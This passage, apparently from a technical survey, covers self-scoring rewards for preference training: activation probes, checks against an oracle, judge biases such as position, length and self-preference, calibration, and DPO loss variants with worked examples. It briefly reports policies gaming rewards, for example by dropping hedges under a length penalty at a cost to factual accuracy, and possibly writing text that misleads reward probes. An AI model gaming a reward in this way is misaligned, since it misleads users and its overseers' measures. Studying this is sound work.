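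The table gives average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks after training on MATH. The figures for Selective Internal Feedback come from the end of training, and those for the other methods from their best checkpoint:

| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.7% | 24.0% | 39.2% |
| Average self-certainty (Intuitor) | 24.9% | 34.5% | 43.5% |
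| Majority vote (TTRL) | 27.1% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Selective Internal Feedback | 26.2% | 39.2% | 45.3% |
| Correct answers | 27.6% | 36.1% | 43.8% |

Selective Internal Feedback outperformed average self-certainty with all three models, and its gains lasted to the end of training. The majority vote was still better for Llama, but for the two Qwen models, Selective Internal Feedback beat training on the correct answers. Confidence can't be a better guide to correctness than the correct answers, so some other part of the procedure must be helping, perhaps the choice of which responses to train on.

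The length rule alone explains little of the improvement. When Lu and colleagues added it to Intuitor, final accuracy in one comparison rose from 62.7% to 65.2%, against 72.7% for the full method. The windows don't seem to matter much either. In a separate experiment, removing them lowered average accuracy by 0.5 points, while removing the requirement to beat most other responses lowered it by 1.8. This only weakly supports the idea that hidden weak spots were the main problem.

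Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data Approximates More*, look instead at how confidence develops over the course of the reasoning. Their measure adds up every increase in the log-probability of the final answer $\hat y$ from one reasoning step to the next, ignores the decreases, and divides by the number of steps $T$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\ \log\pi(\hat y\mid x, o_{\le t}) - \log\pi(\hat y\mid x,o_{\le t-1})\big)$$

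Here $o_{\le t}$ is the reasoning up to step $t$. If the answer's probability goes from 0.1 to 0.3, drops to 0.2 and then rises to 0.8, the increases in log probability are 1.10 and 1.39, and the measure is 2.49/3 = 0.83. A value near zero means the reasoning did little to support the answer, for example because the model was already sure before it started. Four experts read the reasoning without knowing these values. They found poorly supported conclusions mostly at low values, but high values did not reliably indicate good reasoning.

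Ma and colleagues therefore use the measure only to decide how much to rely on self-certainty versus a small set of verified solutions. With few verified solutions, their method averaged 54.1% accuracy on a mix of specialist and general benchmarks, compared with 49.4% for Intuitor.

### Reading the score from activations

A model's output may not show everything it has worked out. Before it produces each set of token probabilities, it computes hidden states, or activations, which are long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. A probe is a small classifier that reads a hidden state $h$ and estimates, for example, the chance that an answer is correct:

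$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, not the language model. It requires examples labelled using an outside standard, but not many. *Inside-Out* (2025) uses 2,000 questions to train a probe for factual answers and finds that 1,000 work almost as well.

*Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) uses a probe to score each value in a tool call (a request to another program) from the model's hidden state just before it fills in the value. The probe scores a random correct value above a random incorrect one 93% to 99% of the time, always more often than the value's log-probability does. It helps select examples for fine-tuning, but each subject area needs its own probe. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) scores whole responses with a probe on the activations of a frozen judge model as it processes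 a judge prompt. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses a probe on the policy to predict the reward. The prediction is the baseline for judging a response, and the reward itself still comes from elsewhere.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probes as the reward to reduce false claims in long answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, first labels claims as true or false using web search, and the probes learn to predict its labels. One probe locates claims in the text and another estimates whether each is false. If a claim looks false, the policy must keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes grade the retractions and corrections. The reward is this grade multiplied by scores from the base model for clarity and relevance. This reward costs about one ninetieth as much as having Gemini do the grading.

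The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the starting model as it processes the policy's text, so the policy can't raise its reward just by changing its own activations. It might still learn to write text that misleads the probes.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues report 58% fewer false claims, but most of this reduction came from using the probes while the model was answering. Inserting retractions and corrections into the text as the model wrote it accounted for 35 points, partly because the insertions influenced what the model wrote next. The errors that the insertions fixed accounted for another 13 points. Only 10 points came from the trained policy making fewer false claims. The full result also relied on choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Without the insertions, the reduction was 31%, about what the untrained model achieved with monitoring and insertions.

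A probe can also label preference pairs for DPO. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) does this with a single probe and with the average of ten, and reports that the training can make a model less toxic. This is a proof of concept, since an ordinary classifier can already recognise toxic text from the words alone. Probes would be more valuable against deception, where the text may look fine and only the activations reveal the deception, but the paper does not test this.

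## Checking whether the scores track quality

Each of these scores depends on an assumption that holds for some models and tasks but not others. Testing a score on the policy's own responses takes little compute compared with a training run, and it can catch a bad score before a run is wasted on it.

### A check before training

1. Take prompts from the set meant for training and sample several responses to each from the current policy.
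2. Score the responses exactly as training would, with the same judge prompt, number of grades and length penalty.
3. Have an oracle (people, a stronger model or a program that checks answers) compare a few hundred pairs without seeing the scores.
4. Compute how often the score and the oracle prefer the same response (pairwise accuracy), how similarly they order several responses to one prompt (rank correlation), and whether the score's confidence matches its accuracy (calibration).

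If training will use only the best and worst of several responses, the oracle should mostly judge pairs of that kind, because the scores' accuracy on those pairs is the accuracy of the training labels. DICE's comparison with GPT-4o used such pairs.

Suppose the score agrees with the oracle on 140 of 200 pairs. The 95% interval is

$$0.70 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times 0.30}{200}} = 0.70 \pm 0.064$$

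or about 64% to 76%. That rules out guessing, but it can't separate a 70% score from a 66% one. Halving the interval takes 800 pairs. The formula also treats the pairs as independent, so 200 pairs from 200 prompts are worth more than 200 pairs from 20.

The oracle makes mistakes too. If it picks the wrong response 10% of the time at random, a measured accuracy of 70% corresponds to a true accuracy of 75%, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. It is a worse problem if the oracle shares the score's biases, because the score then looks more accurate than it is.

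Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. With four responses, swapping two neighbours lowers it to 0.8, while swapping the best and the worst lowers it to −0.8. It therefore penalises large mistakes more than small ones, unlike pairwise accuracy when each pair counts equally. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) simulated judges that all agreed with people on 60% of pairs. The judges whose errors fell on pairs of responses far apart in quality produced much worse rankings than the others.

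They found something similar with real models that ranked school texts by how easy they were to understand. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict on only 22% of pairs when the two texts were swapped, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet their rank correlations with teachers' ratings were 0.68 and 0.69. Each ranking drew on many comparisons, so errors on close pairs could average out. A preference pair usually gets only one label, but a wrong label does little harm when the two responses are nearly equal. Accuracy is therefore worth reporting separately for pairs that the oracle rates as clearly different.

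Calibration applies to scores that imply a probability. For implicit rewards, that probability is $\sigma$ of the difference between the two rewards. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the $N$ pairs into bins $B$ by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_B \frac{|B|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}(B) - \mathrm{confidence}(B)\big|$$

Suppose the scores assign 90% confidence to half of the 200 pairs and are right for 75% of them, and assign 78% confidence to the other half and are right for 65%. Overall accuracy is still 70%, and the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.13 = 0.14. This error matters if training uses the size of the score and not just the order of the responses.

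### Why benchmark accuracy is not enough

Public benchmarks such as RewardBench already come with labels, but their responses come from other models. As *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out, training applies the score only to responses from the current policy. A benchmark can therefore make a score look better or worse than it would be in training. DLMA's contrasting prompts did far better on Llama 2's own responses than on an existing dataset, so a benchmark would have underestimated them.

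More often, a policy's own responses should be the harder test, because they resemble one another. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected two sets of six answers to each of 650 questions. One set came from six models of very different ability and the other from Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. Judges compared every pair in both orders. These are the shares of pairs on which the two verdicts conflicted:

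| Judge | Answers from six models | Answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22% | 57% |
| People (on 50 questions) | 15% | 33% |

Different people judged the two orders, so the human figures include ordinary disagreement. The models' figures include randomness as well as sensitivity to order. Still, a judge that looks reliable when comparing different models can be close to useless for choosing among samples from a single model.

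Accuracy is also a poor predictor of training results. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight reward models with benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5. Policies trained on them with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even with accuracy measures that ignored errors unlikely to do harm.

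In their theory, a wrong score matters little if the policy almost never writes the response, or if the score is below the policy's average, so that training discourages the response anyway. Scoring a decent answer too low can even help if the policy writes it often and rarely writes an excellent one. Rewarding the decent answer would make it more common at the excellent one's expense, and training could stall there.

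The theory covers reinforcement learning rather than DPO, and the experiments used another reward model's scores as the "true" quality. But the results are a good reason to follow a successful check with a short trial run before committing to a long one.

### What random and systematic errors do

At the start of DPO training, when the policy still equals the reference model, every pair has the same weight, so swapping the chosen and rejected responses just reverses the sign of the pair's gradient. If $g$ is the expected update with correct labels and a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong, the expected update is

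$$(1-\varepsilon)\,g + \varepsilon\,(-g) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,g$$

With 30% errors, the average update is (0.7 − 0.3)$g$ = 0.4$g$, which points in the right direction but is 40% as large as it would be without errors. Because the noise from pair to pair is about as large as before, getting an equally reliable direction takes roughly six times as many pairs (1/0.4² ≈ 6).

Wrong labels slow learning more as training goes on. Once the policy favours the better response by a margin of 0.8, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.31 and a mislabelled one has a weight of 0.69. With 30% of pairs mislabelled, the net push towards the better response is 0.7 × 0.31 − 0.3 × 0.69 = 0.01, compared with 0.31 for clean labels. If the policy can't distinguish mislabelled pairs from correctly labelled ones, the margin stops growing at log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A large model trained on the same pairs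 many times may instead memorise individual wrong labels.

Random errors at least have no direction of their own. Take 200 pairs in which the better response is the longer one exactly half the time, and two scores that are both 70% accurate:

| | Correct when the longer response is better | Correct when the shorter response is better | Longer response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
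| Errors that favour length | 100 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 160 of 200 |

Training on the first set of labels teaches the policy nothing about length. In the second set, the longer response is the chosen one in 80% of pairs, so the policy learns to write longer responses, although length had nothing to do with quality. Adding more pairs averages out the random errors but reinforces the length bias. The two scores have the same pairwise accuracy, so known biases need a separate test.

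### Preference for its own answers

A preference for its own writing sounds like the most damaging bias a self-scoring model could have. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) traces how the evidence for this bias developed. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models favoured their own news summaries, and that this preference was correlated with their ability to recognise them. But a model that writes better summaries should favour its own, so later work, including that of Wataoka and colleagues (2024), used outside labels to identify cases where a model wrongly preferred its own answer.

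Roytburg and colleagues argue that even these cases don't prove favouritism. A model that got a question wrong is likely to be a poor judge of answers to that question, whoever wrote them. To test this, they replace the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and measure how much the judge's probability of voting for it changes. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained.

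In their rerun of the summarisation experiments, the effect reversed. GPT-4 had given its own inferior summaries of CNN articles a 49% chance of winning, but it gave other models' inferior summaries about 18 points more. Some models, especially large ones, favoured themselves. On MMLU, this preference was 3 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and rose with each increase in size, reaching 19 points for the 72-billion-parameter model.

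Authorship labels can cause self-preference even when a judge doesn't recognise its own style. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference when judges didn't know the source. When quality was equal, judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as someone else's, whether or not the label was true. The simplest correction is to leave authorship out of the judge prompt. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that rewriting all responses in one style also helps.

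If both responses in a pair come from the policy and both get the same bonus, the bonus cancels and this bias doesn't affect their ranking. The bonus does matter when a method compares the policy's responses with text from people or other models, or when it keeps only responses above a fixed score. A bias towards the policy's most typical responses would not cancel, even within a pair from the policy. One way to check for this second bias is to see whether, in pairs the score ranks wrongly, the response it prefers tends to have the higher probability per token.

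### Order of presentation

The order of responses matters only when a judge prompt contains two of them, and its effect varies greatly between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges on pairs of summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inconsistent on 908 pairs. It chose the second summary in both orders for 794 of these, and the first in both orders for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was inconsistent on 142 pairs and had a much weaker preference for the second position (68 pairs, against 38 for the first). Order can have a larger effect when the texts are long. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini picked the same position in both orders for 78.7% of the pairs in one dataset.

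Asking in both orders and averaging, as Lee and colleagues did, both tests for this bias and reduces it. To see why averaging works, add an order term $b$ to the Bradley-Terry model, an approach that *DIAL* (2026) traces back to the 1970s:

$$P(\text{first response wins}) = \sigma(r_{\text{first}} - r_{\text{second}} + b)$$

Suppose response A is better than B by 0.6, but the judge favours the second position by 1.0, so $b = -1.0$. When A comes first, it wins with probability $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%. When it comes second, it wins with probability $\sigma(1.6)$, or 83%. The verdict from a single query could therefore depend on the order, but the average of the two probabilities, 62%, correctly favours A.

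Asking again in the opposite order only when the judge seems unsure would miss most of the contradictory verdicts. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models compared search results in both orders. On about three quarters of the pairs where a judge's two verdicts contradicted each other, the judge was more than 95% confident both times. Averaging the two results turns such a pair into a near-tie, which training can drop.

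Swapping doesn't help with randomness, or with criteria that shift from one pair to the next. To keep the criteria fixed, Feng and colleagues had the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair of answers, which reduced conflicting verdicts by 16%. Having several copies of a model debate made verdicts less consistent in most of their tests.

### Length

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias by subtracting accuracy on pairs where the shorter response is better from accuracy on pairs where the longer one is better. In the example with 200 pairs, the score with random errors gets 70 − 70 = 0 points, and the biased one gets 100 − 40 = 60.

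This test needs oracle labels, and longer responses may differ in ways other than length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) instead pads a response with filler, which a good judge should not reward, and cuts a response short, which a good judge should detect. Claude slightly preferred the unpadded versions (−0.12 on the paper's scale) and identified the complete response 96% of the time. Llama preferred the padded versions (+0.44) but still identified the complete response 88% of the time, so a judge that can usually detect missing content can still reward filler.

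Length bias can account for a lot of apparent progress. *Penalizing Length* (2025) cites earlier work by Singhal and colleagues, in which a reward based on length alone reproduced much of the gain from training on human preferences.

The usual corrections for length bias are a length penalty, as in DICE, or a rule that picks the shorter of two similarly scored responses. Both need to be checked within prompts, because a preference pair only compares responses to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a published correction that had reduced the average correlation between reward and length across a whole benchmark from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, all four of the strongest reward models favoured shorter responses after the correction, and for three of them this bias was larger than the original one. In one case in *One Bias After Another*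 (2026), a correction based on probes was meant to reduce the correlation with length but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44.

### When correcting one bias feeds another

A correction can also remove the bias it targets and still leave the policy worse off. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on an outside reward model, subtracting a penalty for every 100 tokens, and repeated each setting with four random seeds. Without the penalty, the policy's confidence and factual accuracy stayed where they had been before training. This is what the strongest penalty changed:

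| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a check that used only MMLU would have missed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the loss of hedging to reward models scoring confident text higher and to hedges making responses longer. When training penalizes length, dropping hedges is an easy way to keep the reward high.

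The experiment shows convincingly that the penalty caused the drop in accuracy. It is less certain that the pressure moved from length to confidence, because confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen. Shorter answers may have left out reasoning that the model needed.

They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can detect the problem, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. They construct four cases that look identical on the test set and differ only in the reference model. In one, the correction works cleanly. In the other three, it works with a side effect, moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. The outcome depends on which responses the policy learns to produce during training, and a fixed test set doesn't contain them.

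Comparing the policies that result with and without the correction does work. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with a short training run, or by picking the highest-scoring of many samples, using at least two different reference models. They would track correctness together with length, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough information to rule out substitution. For self-scoring, following their advice means running the check a second time on responses from a briefly trained policy, because a length penalty that looks right on the first batch may not be right on the next.

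### Whether models know what they know

Overconfidence affects every score that uses the size of a probability, but the early evidence was encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) asked models whether their own answers were true and found that the probability of "True" helped predict whether an answer was correct, especially when the prompt included examples.

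Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, find that current open models still have this ability. They use the probability of "Yes" for open questions and the probability of the chosen label for classification. Across seven tasks, a correct answer from Qwen3-4B had higher confidence than a wrong one about 81% of the time, a measure known as AUROC, for which guessing gives 50%. But the confidence values were too extreme, often close to 0 or 1. Xie and colleagues then trained the model further in three ways on the same data:

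| | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Imitating correct answers | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO make confidence less reliable, but their results support a weaker claim. Calibration error fell after both, which they attribute to higher accuracy, and AUROC barely changed after GRPO. DPO did make confidence somewhat worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially on GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.63. Imitation was clearly better on both measures. Their explanation is that imitation fits the model's probabilities to how often answers occur in the data, while DPO rewards only a wider gap between two responses.

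The damage is easier to see when we compare these models with ones that have had no such training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. Calibration error rose from 0.07 to 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.04 to 0.24 for Qwen3-4B, although accuracy improved. The tuned versions had been through several kinds of training, so we can't attribute the whole increase to preference training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests another cause: most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

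Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models asked whether an answer was correct gave "True" about 16 points more probability when the answer appeared as their own reply than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. Presenting the answer as the user's therefore corrects yes-or-no scores without extra computation. This may not change which of two responses scores higher, since it lowers both scores, but it helps if training keeps only responses above a threshold.

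With a few hundred oracle labels, one can also correct the probabilities directly by dividing their log-odds by a constant, which keeps the responses in the same order. In the earlier example, dividing by 2 turns 90% into 75% and 78% into 65%, which matches the observed accuracy in both halves.

The constant may not stay right for long. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model that checked its own reasoning flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO and about 45% afterwards. The trained model was more accurate, so its remaining errors may have been harder to spot, but a score that relied on these checks would still have missed a larger share of errors. The accuracy and calibration of a self-score therefore need measuring again whenever training changes the policy.

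## Turning scores into preference pairs, weights and offsets

A score that passes these checks can be used in training in several ways, some of which rely on it more than others. Pairing the best response with the worst requires only that the score ranks them correctly. Using the size of the score, for example to weight pairs, also requires that a bigger difference in score means a bigger or more certain difference in quality. A score with good pairwise accuracy but poor calibration can therefore be good enough for pairing responses but not for uses that depend on its size.

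### Using the order

If four responses to a prompt score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, most self-scoring methods train on the highest-scoring response against the lowest. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) describes pairing every two responses with different scores, which would give six pairs here. The extra pairs need no extra samples, but they include close ones such as 0.7 against 0.6, whose labels are more likely to be wrong.

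Taking more samples widens the gap between the best and worst scores, but it also makes the top response more likely to be one whose score is too high. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, derives this effect for an inaccurate verifier, where sampling more solutions raises the share of wrong ones among those that enter the training set as correct. It also argues that the best of 16 solutions and a random failure form a pair that is too easy, because the model can learn to tell them apart by surface features.

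The simplest use of the size is a filter, which keeps a pair only if

$$s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l) > \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. This helps when the errors are mostly in close pairs, as they were with DLMA's contrasting prompts. It can't remove a pair that the score gets confidently wrong, and a high threshold leaves little data.

### Putting the size into the loss

The size can also change the loss of each pair. With $m$ for the margin, the main options are:

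$$\text{soft label } p: \quad -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

$$\text{weight } w: \quad -w\log\sigma(m)$$

$$\text{offset } \Delta: \quad -\log\sigma(m-\Delta)$$

$$\text{regression target } t: \quad (m-t)^2$$

A soft label is the estimated probability that the chosen response is better. A weight makes the pair count for more or less, as in ScPO's vote-weighted loss. An offset requires a wider margin before the loss becomes small, and a regression target sets the value the margin should have.

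To compare the losses, suppose training has brought the margin $m$ between the two answers about the sky to 0.4. The gradient weight, which scales the push towards the chosen response, is $\sigma(-m)$ for plain DPO. For the other losses, in the order above, it is $p-\sigma(m)$, $w\,\sigma(-m)$, $\sigma(\Delta-m)$ and $2(t-m)$.

| | Loss | Gradient weight | Margin at which the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|
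| Plain DPO | 0.513 | 0.401 | none |
| Soft label of 0.8 | 0.593 | 0.201 | 1.39 |
| Weight of 0.6 | 0.308 | 0.241 | none |
| Offset of 0.5 | 0.744 | 0.525 | none |
| Regression target of 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.5 |

Now suppose the label is wrong and the chosen answer is the one about the sea. Every row then pushes the policy towards the wrong answer. The offset does the most damage, and the damage grows with the confidence of the score. The weight of 0.6 slows the damage but doesn't limit it. The soft label halves the push, stops it at a margin of $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$, and reverses it beyond that. A soft label of 0.55 would already reverse the push at a margin of 0.4, because it implies a margin of only 0.20. The regression target stops the push soonest here, but only because it is small.

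Regression relies on the score the most. The best policy's margin equals the true difference in reward, so the score difference is the right target if the score is a reward in the right units. If the scores are ten times too large, the targets are too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends IPO's squared loss, which has the same target for every pair, when the share of wrong labels is unknown, on the grounds that mislabelled pairs have bounded influence. The loss does bound the target margin for these pairs, but it doesn't bound their gradient. At a margin of −4, the gradient weight is 0.98 with plain DPO and 9 with a regression target of 0.5.

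If the overall share of wrong labels $\varepsilon$ is known, the same guide gives a debiased loss:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big] - \varepsilon\,\big[-\log\sigma(-m)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With 20% wrong labels, the debiased loss raises the gradient weight of the worked pair to 0.735, whereas a soft label of 0.8 lowers it to 0.201. The soft label stops the policy from becoming more certain than the labels are. The debiased loss increases each pair's weight so that the correct labels cancel out the wrong ones on average. If the same pair had the opposite label, its weight would be 0.932 in the wrong direction, and the average over many such pairs is 0.8 × 0.735 − 0.2 × 0.932 = 0.401, which equals the weight from clean data. This works only if the errors are random, and a single wrong pair does more harm than under plain DPO.

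Finally, the score $s(x,y)$ can replace the reward $r(x,y)$ in the penalised objective that reinforcement learning maximises. The score must then be accurate for responses that the policy has not yet written. If a response has an undeserved high score, training makes it more probable each time the policy samples it, so the policy samples it more often.

### Why the score stays constant during differentiation

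If the policy computes its own soft labels, weights or offsets, they depend on the parameters being trained, so training software would normally differentiate through them too. Programmers prevent this with a "stop-gradient", which makes the software treat these values as constants. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) explain in *PLC-DPO* that without it, the policy could reduce its loss by changing the label assignment instead of learning from it.

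In the worked pair, the margin of 0.4 implies a 60% chance that the chosen response is better, so using the policy's own confidence as the weight gives $w = \sigma(m) = 0.6$. With $w$ held constant, the gradient weight is 0.24. If the software also differentiates $w$, the gradient weight falls to 0.12. At margins below −0.54, it becomes negative, and training then lowers the loss by making the chosen response less likely, because the weight shrinks faster than the rest of the loss grows. Training could similarly shrink an offset instead of widening the margin.

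A soft label has to come from somewhere other than the policy's current margin, such as a judge prompt or an earlier checkpoint. If the label is the policy's current confidence, $p = \sigma(m)$, the gradient weight $p - \sigma(m)$ is zero and the pair has no effect. Differentiating through $p$ would produce a gradient, but a bad one, because it would push every margin further from zero in the direction it already points.

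### DPO with an offset

The offset in the table comes from Amini and colleagues, who wanted DPO to distinguish a slightly better response from a much better one. Their derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which is equivalent to adding random noise to the two implicit rewards and asking how often the chosen response comes out ahead. (The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the right.) If the chosen response has to come out ahead by at least $\Delta$, the probability is $\sigma(m-\Delta)$, and its negative logarithm is the new loss. The offset depends on the difference between the two scores:

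$$\Delta = \alpha\, f\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ scales the offset. At $\alpha = 0$ the method is plain DPO. Amini and colleagues mostly used $f = \log$ and $\alpha = 1$.

The logarithm makes the offset negative whenever the scores differ by less than 1. At the start of training, when the margin is 0, a pair with score difference $d$ has a gradient weight of $d/(1+d)$. A difference of 0.1 gives 0.09 and a difference of 1.8 gives 0.64, compared with 0.5 for every pair under plain DPO. The method therefore also works as a soft filter, giving more weight to clear pairs and very little to close ones.

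Amini and colleagues tested the offset method on three tasks. In the first, GPT-2 Large wrote film reviews and a sentiment classifier scored how positive they were. They trained with 14 values of $\beta$ and looked for the best trade-offs between positive sentiment and closeness to the starting model. With 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 pairs, the offset method produced 100%, 66% and 100% of the best trade-offs, respectively. The second task was to make a 2.7-billion-parameter model less toxic. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while the offset method cut it nearly in half. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods' results were much closer.

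The third task used people's ratings of Reddit summaries on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 preferred the offset model's summaries to DPO's 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time at five sampling temperatures. Each temperature was tested on only 100 posts, so only the 62% is clearly above chance. The evidence is therefore strongest where the same classifier supplied the scores and evaluated the result, so errors in its scores could not count against the method. Using the model's own scores would be a harder test. Self-refined DPO, from Yu and colleagues, takes its offset from the policy's own probabilities.

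Other scaling functions also beat DPO in the film-review task, but without the logarithm, the model had to move more than twice as far from its starting point to reach the same sentiment.

An offset keeps gradient weights high later in training, when they would normally fade, and part of its benefit may come from this rather than from the scores. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weights high without scores, by adjusting $\beta$ during training so that the average margin stays near a target. For Llama-3-8B, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 19.2% with DPO to 22.7%. A test of self-scored offsets should therefore include a run in which every pair gets the average offset.

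### Two opposite rules for selecting pairs

These methods start with a score, and training then produces the margin. Other methods use a model's margin on an existing pair to decide whether to train on that pair, and they differ in which pairs they keep.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the pairs with the smallest margins. They compute the margins with a Llama-3 model that has already been through DPO and its reference model, keep the lowest 10%, and train a different model on those. Their argument is that the DPO gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ is largest when the margin is small, so these pairs have the most to teach. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval for a Llama-3.1-8B model after DPO on four datasets:

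| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest-margin 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human preferences) | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% |

Training on the selected tenth of the pairs matched training on the full dataset, and on Skywork it reduced total computing time from 126 to 83 minutes. But a random tenth scored only about one point lower. When Qi and colleagues trained reward models on the selected pairs, reasoning accuracy was lower than with random pairs for three of the four datasets.

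The gradient argument also has gaps. The model in training starts with the same gradient weight on every pair, regardless of the selecting model's margins. The argument also assumes that margins are not negative, but the ranking puts the most negative margins first. If the selecting model disagrees with more than a tenth of the labels, every pair the method keeps has a negative margin and so looks mislabelled.

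Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, drop those pairs. They train six models with DPO on random halves of the data and measure each pair's loss under the models that did not train on it. A high loss means a low or negative margin, so the loss ranks pairs by the same kind of quantity. Training on only the easier half of UltraFeedback gave length-controlled win rates of 24.9% for Llama-3-8B and 27.1% for Mistral-7B, compared with 18.2% and 15.1% for DPO on all the pairs.

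Gao and colleagues then asked whether the hard pairs were simply mislabelled. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not prevent the drop in performance. This shows that the hardest pairs were not mostly mislabelled, but a large minority could have been, since reversing every label would spoil as many as it fixed. In a more direct test, reversing only the labels that an outside reward model disputed raised Llama's win rate by less than a point. Gao and colleagues conclude that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. On a smaller dataset, the best share of pairs to train on rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one, which supports this conclusion.

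Qi and colleagues report that their rule beats Gao and colleagues' method, but the comparison is inconclusive. They let that method use only 10% of the data instead of half, and they describe it as selecting by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, which doesn't match Gao and colleagues' description. A negative margin may also mean different things in the two studies, because the selecting model in one had already learned from other preference data, while those in the other had seen only half of the dataset in question.

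Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, suggest keeping hard pairs but training on them with a different loss. They count a pair as hard when its two responses have close ratings in the dataset, not when a model's margin is small. In their experiments, training on hard pairs with DPO made results worse, which they attribute to DPO's tendency to lower the probability of both responses when the two are similar. Their method runs DPO on the easy pairs and then trains the model to imitate the chosen responses from the hard ones. This outperformed both running DPO on all pairs and discarding the hard ones. It also makes wrong labels less harmful, because the model still imitates a good response, even if it is the slightly worse of the two.

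### Learning how far to trust each label

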